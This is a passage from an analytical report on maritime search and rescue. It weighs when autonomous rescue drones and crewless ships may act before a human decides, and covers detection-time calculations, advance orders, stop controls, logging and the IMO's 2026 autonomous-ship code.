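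More staff would fix the unanswered calls, the missed reviews and the problem of an SMC who spends the night on the phone. The other two remedies also need more staff, because someone has to read the software's alerts and run the searches that a cautious rule keeps open. Dover now assigns two team leaders to every watch, one of them only for small boats. But extra officers who also believed that callers exaggerate would probably have closed Charlie's case too, so hiring alone would fix only part of what went wrong that night.

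None of these remedies would do much when a rescue centre has the facts and does not act. The Ombudsman suggested that Frontex provide aerial surveillance only to states that agree to answer its offers of help and explain any refusal, and that it consider withdrawing from states that persistently violate fundamental rights. Withdrawal would also remove aircraft that find boats, so people at sea could be the first harmed.

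## May a machine act before a person has decided?

The officers at Dover had hours to change their minds about Charlie, but someone who falls off a ship may have only minutes. The ship keeps moving while the person drifts, and by the time the crew has stopped, lowered a boat and begun to look, a head among the waves is hard to find. If a machine could start searching while people were still working out what had happened, someone might die because it had to wait for their approval.

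### A drone for people overboard

The Technical University of Denmark is developing such a machine, a drone described in its *Drones to the rescue* (2026). The drone is 2.4 metres across, weighs 24.8 kilos, can carry another 20, and has colour, infrared and thermal cameras. It can fly for 30 minutes and search up to one square kilometre, depending on the weather and its load. Its software uses the ship's data on wind and current, and the time since the fall, to estimate where the person has drifted. It then plans a route that avoids searching the same water twice. In the team's design paper, *UAV Design for Fully Autonomous Man Overboard Detection*, the drone also delivers an inflatable device with a satellite-positioning marker, reports the person's position to the ship and flies back.

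The inflatable could matter as much as the search. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* repeats DTU's figures, which come from the Life Jacket Association. In water of 4 to 10°C, a life jacket can extend survival from 30–60 minutes to as much as three hours. But the person has to get into it, and very cold water can disable their hands within about ten minutes.

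The drone is still a prototype. DTU has tested it on land and over the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, where it searched for a mannequin in a heated vest. DTU says results so far show the drone would locate more than 80% of people in distress, but doesn't give the number of flights, the sea conditions or the false detections, or say whether the figure comes from flights at sea or simulated searches. A heated vest may also show up better on a thermal camera than someone whose wet clothes have cooled. Before landing, a drone may have to hover for up to five minutes, a sixth of its flying time, while it predicts how the deck will tilt. The team is developing a method that it says takes about three seconds. DTU's *Autonomous aerial robotics for search and rescue in man overboard incidents* lists the PhD project behind the drone as running until the end of November 2026.

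According to New Atlas, the drone takes off automatically after a man-overboard event is confirmed, but it's unclear who or what confirms it. If an officer does, a person has already made the most important decision, even if the drone flies itself. The machine would act first only if a sensor confirms the event. The Royal Navy has tested drones for the same job with a remote pilot, according to Marine Industry News' *Man-overboard-saving drones tested off Portsmouth*. A pilot can judge the scene, but a ship that relies on one needs a pilot on call day and night.

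The TEKEVER drone that dropped a lifeboat in the Italian Coast Guard's 2024 exercise automated a different step, the timing of the release. Port Technology International's *Italian Coast Guard tests autonomous drone lifeboat* lists optical and infrared cameras, radar, and receivers for ships' tracking signals and distress beacons. The software times the drop so that the raft lands close to the casualty but at a safe distance, allowing for the weather and limits in the flight plan. The raft holds up to eight people, according to UAS Vision's *TEKEVER Drone Successfully Demonstrates Lifeboat Deployment in Italian Coast Guard SAR Exercise*. Both accounts follow the company's announcement. They report a successful drop but not how many attempts it took, how far from the target the raft landed, or whether anyone approved the drop beforehand.

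Software should be better than people at timing the drop of a raft from an aircraft. An aircraft flying at 60 knots covers about 31 metres a second, so an operator who reacts one second late misses by that distance. A person can still decide whether to drop the raft at all and leave the timing to software.

### What does waiting cost?

Suppose a passenger falls overboard and the ship records the exact place and time. The estimate of drift may be wrong by up to one knot in any direction, so the passenger could be anywhere in a circle whose radius grows by about 31 metres a minute. If a drone can effectively sweep 0.3 km² in one flight, the random-search formula used to plan searches gives the chance of detection for a circle of any size. The calculation ignores further drift during the flight and anything that hides the passenger from the cameras.

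| Minutes from fall to search | Radius | Area | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 154 m | 0.07 km² | 98% |
| 10 | 309 m | 0.30 km² | 63% |
| 15 | 463 m | 0.67 km² | 36% |
| 20 | 617 m | 1.20 km² | 22% |

Doubling the delay makes the circle's area four times as large. With an error of one knot, the circle is bigger than one square kilometre, the limit DTU gives for the drone, after about 18 minutes. One knot is a large error, though, and with half a knot the circle would take about 37 minutes to reach that size.

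In percentage terms, the search area grows fastest in the first minutes. Between the fifth minute and the sixth, it grows by 44%. The overdue fishing boat had sunk six and a half hours before the first rescue craft left, and by then another minute would have added about half a percent. The argument for letting a machine act before a person has decided is therefore strong when someone has just fallen overboard and very weak for most decisions in a long search.

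It also depends on somebody or something noticing the fall. A ship at 18 knots covers 5.6 kilometres in ten minutes. If the crew knows only that the passenger fell during those ten minutes, even a strip 200 metres wide along the ship's track covers 1.1 km², more than the drone can search. According to DTU's design paper, more than 85% of people who fall from ships die, while the cruise industry's figure, which New Atlas quotes, is more than 70% for 2009 to 2019. Some of those people presumably died because nobody saw them fall, and a reliable alarm would have helped them more than a drone that launches itself.

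Launching on every alarm can also injure people. Suppose a ship has one false alarm a day and one real fall every three years. The drone would make about 1,100 unnecessary launches for each real fall. If one launch in 10,000 seriously injured somebody on deck, there would be 0.11 serious injuries for each real fall, and at one in 1,000 there would be more than one. An officer could prevent most of these launches by checking the camera footage for half a minute. In the example, that delay lowers the chance of detection from 98% to 96%.

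A sensible arrangement would be for the drone to get ready at once and take off after 30 seconds unless an officer stops it. The passenger then doesn't depend on an officer who is busy on the radio. But after hundreds of false alarms, an officer may press stop without looking. The shipping line would have to check cancelled launches against the footage, and change the arrangement if any of those alarms had been real.

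### Which acts can people authorise in advance?

Ships already carry rescue equipment that acts without anyone's approval. For example, many liferafts have a release that uses water pressure to free them when the ship sinks. Few people would want an officer to have to approve the release, because a surveyor can test the trigger and a mistaken release does little harm. A trigger that depends on detecting a person in the water is much harder to test.

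When people authorise an act in advance, they decide about cases they haven't seen. This is reasonable if a competent officer would nearly always make the same decision whatever the details, and if a mistake would have minor consequences or be easy to undo.

Launching a drone meets both conditions if the crew keeps people off the launch area, because someone can recall the drone and the main loss is battery charge. Searching is even safer if the drone stays clear of helicopters and their pilots know it is there.

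A drone cannot take back a life jacket it has dropped. If it carries only one and mistakes a buoy for a swimmer, it has none left for the real swimmer. Carrying a spare would make that mistake much less serious. Where a drone drops a raft also matters. In the drift example used earlier for planning a search, a raft drifts 0.4 knots faster than a swimmer, or about 12 metres a minute. A raft dropped 50 metres downwind of the swimmer drifts away from them, while one dropped 50 metres directly upwind reaches them in about four minutes. Software can apply this upwind rule more reliably than a hurried operator. An advance order could therefore allow a drop to a lone swimmer whom the detector has marked in several pictures, giving an officer a few seconds to stop it if the radio link is working.

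A person should decide at the time whether a drone leaves one casualty for another, because good officers could disagree about the right choice. Suppose the drone has found a man holding a lifebuoy, and its camera then marks something 400 metres away that may be a child or may be foam. The right choice depends on how tired the man looks, how near the rescue boat is and how convincing the mark is. The drone still needs a default in case the link fails. It could stay until the man has a life jacket that transmits his position, because rescuers can then find him without the drone. Under the Royal Navy's idea, the drone would hover over the man until rescuers arrive, which would protect him but could abandon the child.

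But a person isn't always the better judge of such choices. With forty people in the water, no operator could compare them quickly enough, and a simple rule, such as dropping flotation devices where most of them are, would probably save more lives.

A crowded boat calls for the most caution, because people may stand up or move to one side to reach a drone or a raft, and this can capsize an overloaded inflatable. The boat that Dover called Charlie carried about 33 people, so an eight-person raft dropped beside it would have left about 25 without a place. TEKEVER's announcement covers drops near vessels as well as people, but an order given in advance should only let the drone watch a crowded boat from a distance while an operator decides what to do. The order should also allow for the boat breaking up, because waiting is then the greater danger to the people in the water.

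### Limits, a way to stop, and a record

An advance order should name the person who gave it and the date it expires. It should set limits on wind, height, distance from the ship and the number of drops, and specify the battery charge at which the drone must return. It should also list the situations in which the drone must stop and ask, and state what it does if nobody answers.

Such an order can give a person more control than approving each act as it arises. A master who signs it in port has days to learn what the detector misses, while an officer with ten seconds to approve a drop can do little more than press the button. But the master signs without evidence about the particular case. Of the five tests of control, the order does better on knowledge and time but worse on evidence, so it should cover only acts for which the missing evidence would rarely change the decision.

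The crew needs two controls to stop the drone safely. One should make it climb away and return, because switching off the motors could drop 25 kilos on a swimmer. The other should prevent it from dropping its payload while the search continues. Both should work even if the search software has failed. One named person should hold both controls, and a helicopter pilot needs a quick way to reach that person.

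The record should contain the order, the software version, the time of the alarm, the pictures that led to each drop, and every use of the stop controls. It should also show the track the drone flew and the water its cameras could not see properly, information the SMC needs the same night.

### A cargo ship with its master ashore

The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships sets rules on human control for much larger craft. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The code excludes ships that governments use for non-commercial service, so it would not cover a coast guard's own uncrewed rescue vessel.

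Under the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the master, whether aboard or in a remote operations centre ashore, should have the means to intervene. Operators should be able to interpret the system's output, and to supervise and override the system. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. The override for navigation should be simple, work independently of the system it controls and take effect immediately.

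The ship's software may alter course to avoid a collision without anyone's approval. But where the software handles the voyage plan, the master should approve any change to the plan, which would normally include diverting to a casualty. An uncrewed ship could therefore steer round a liferaft by itself, but would need the master's approval before turning back for it.

That delay may be short if the master is watching. But one centre may run several ships, and a master who takes over in an emergency needs time to understand the situation. The master could order in advance that the ship head for any distress beacon within ten miles and wait a mile away for instructions. The master could still turn the ship back. It is unclear whether such an order would count as approval under the code. According to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the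 committee saw no need at this stage for separate rules on delegating the master's tasks.

Under the code's short chapter on search and rescue, the master should comply with the duty to assist, and the ship should have its own plan for doing so. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely even if there is no crew. Survivors should have a way to talk to the remote operations centre, and safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety.

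These provisions are hard to reconcile with another part of the code, which says the master should be physically aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require a master aboard as soon as the first survivor boarded. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, since the rescue chapter has survivors calling the centre ashore, but a future version should make the exception explicit.

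A flag state can also agree to waive chapters in this part of the code, including the one on rescue, depending on the ship's functions and how its operator plans to use it. The ship would still have to comply with SOLAS.

The code gives detailed guidance on what to record, and the logs should let investigators reconstruct automated decisions. However, the minimum storage period is only 30 days, compared with six months under the EU's AI Act.

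### Does assisting include lifting people out of the water?

The IMRF wants crewless ships to be able to recover people. In 2024, an IMO working group left open whether such ships should only have to give limited assistance, and the IMRF then announced that it would submit a paper to the Maritime Safety Committee. The IMRF argued that crewless ships should meet the same obligations as crewed ones despite the technical challenges, mainly because rescue far from land depends on merchant ships.

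The IMRF got part of what it wanted. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that the committee decided in June 2025 that ships without a crew should be able to assist people in distress. But a ship can assist without taking anybody aboard, by relaying a call, sheltering a raft from the wind or lighting the water. The 2026 code provides for rescue equipment that can be used without a crew, and for survivors once they are aboard. It doesn't specify how many people a ship must be able to recover, or in what sea conditions.

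The legal duty to assist depends on what the ship can do, so an owner who left out recovery gear could truthfully say, every time, that the ship was unable to pick anyone up. The IMRF's demand would close that gap, but it would also add lifting gear, cabins, food and heating to ships that owners may want partly because they need none of these. Designers would also face the hard problem of recovering people whose hands are too numb to climb a net, with no crew member aboard to go down and help.

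The IMRF's argument is stronger where merchant ships are the only rescuers, because a crewless ship that can't recover people replaces one that could. On a short coastal route with a lifeboat station nearby, a ship that can find a casualty, drop a raft and stand by might be enough. The IMO describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited, so the loss is small for now. But ships last for decades, and adding recovery gear later would probably cost more than including it in the original design.

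Crewed ships could become less capable too. During a review of the international convention on seafarers' training, it was suggested that seafarers need less training in search and rescue. The IMRF objects to this. Under the code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the convention's standard, so reducing the requirements could weaken the training of masters ashore as well as crews at sea.

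Governments have time to tighten the code. The committee plans to set up a trial period for gathering experience in December 2026. It aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032, though several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. During the trial period, operators could report every distress alert that an autonomous ship receives, how long its master took to respond and what the ship was able to do. Four ships and two remote centres in a Japanese trial programme could supply some early cases, but collecting many may take years with so few ships.

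### Drones in the manual and aboard the Dattilo

Rescue services have little shared guidance on uncrewed craft. The IAMSAR Manual mentions remotely piloted aircraft only briefly, according to IMRF's *Your Feedback Needed on Use of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in SAR Operations*. The US has proposed new material on both uncrewed aircraft and surface craft, starting with general guidance in selected parts of the Manual and adding detail as services gain experience. The first amendments would go into the 2028 edition. The IMRF supports the proposal and has asked its members what worked and what went wrong when they used drones.

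The May 2026 US paper for ICAO reports no agreed text. ICAO's governing council is developing an interim framework to address what the paper calls "extensive legal concerns", while rescue experts continue their discussions. Starting with general guidance makes sense when practice varies so much. But if the 2028 edition covers only terms and common procedures, a service that wants a drone to drop a life jacket by itself will still have to write its own limits.

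In the Frontex trial with the Italian Coast Guard, two drones aboard the ship Dattilo flew 150 hours, by day and night, between 27 June and 15 July 2026. On the busiest days they flew a combined 20 hours, and they went as far as 150 kilometres from the ship. They sent live video to a display that the ship shared with command centres ashore. Frontex reports that in a rescue exercise on 8 July, one drone located a small inflatable boat and helped coordinate its rescue.

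These figures show that a patrol ship can keep drones in the air for long periods. They do not include the number of boats the drones missed, and Frontex does not say how much the drones did without an operator. Two contractors owned and operated the drones, so before a real rescue the ship's officers would need to settle whether the contractor's operator must obey an order to break off, and who is responsible for a drop.

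Long flights also reduce the need for a machine to act before a person has decided. The DTU drone starts on deck, so any delay before launch uses up the minutes when the passenger has the best chance. A drone already overhead can show an officer the casualty at once, which leaves the officer more time to decide. Few ships could afford 20 hours of flying a day, and a cruise ship in mid-ocean can't count on a patrol vessel nearby. But on a busy crossing such as the Channel, a service could reasonably pay to keep a drone in the air before giving any drone authority to act alone.

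Frontex plans to share its findings with EU states and agencies in the autumn. Knowing how often and why an operator had to take over from the aircraft would be especially useful to anyone drafting limits for the Manual.
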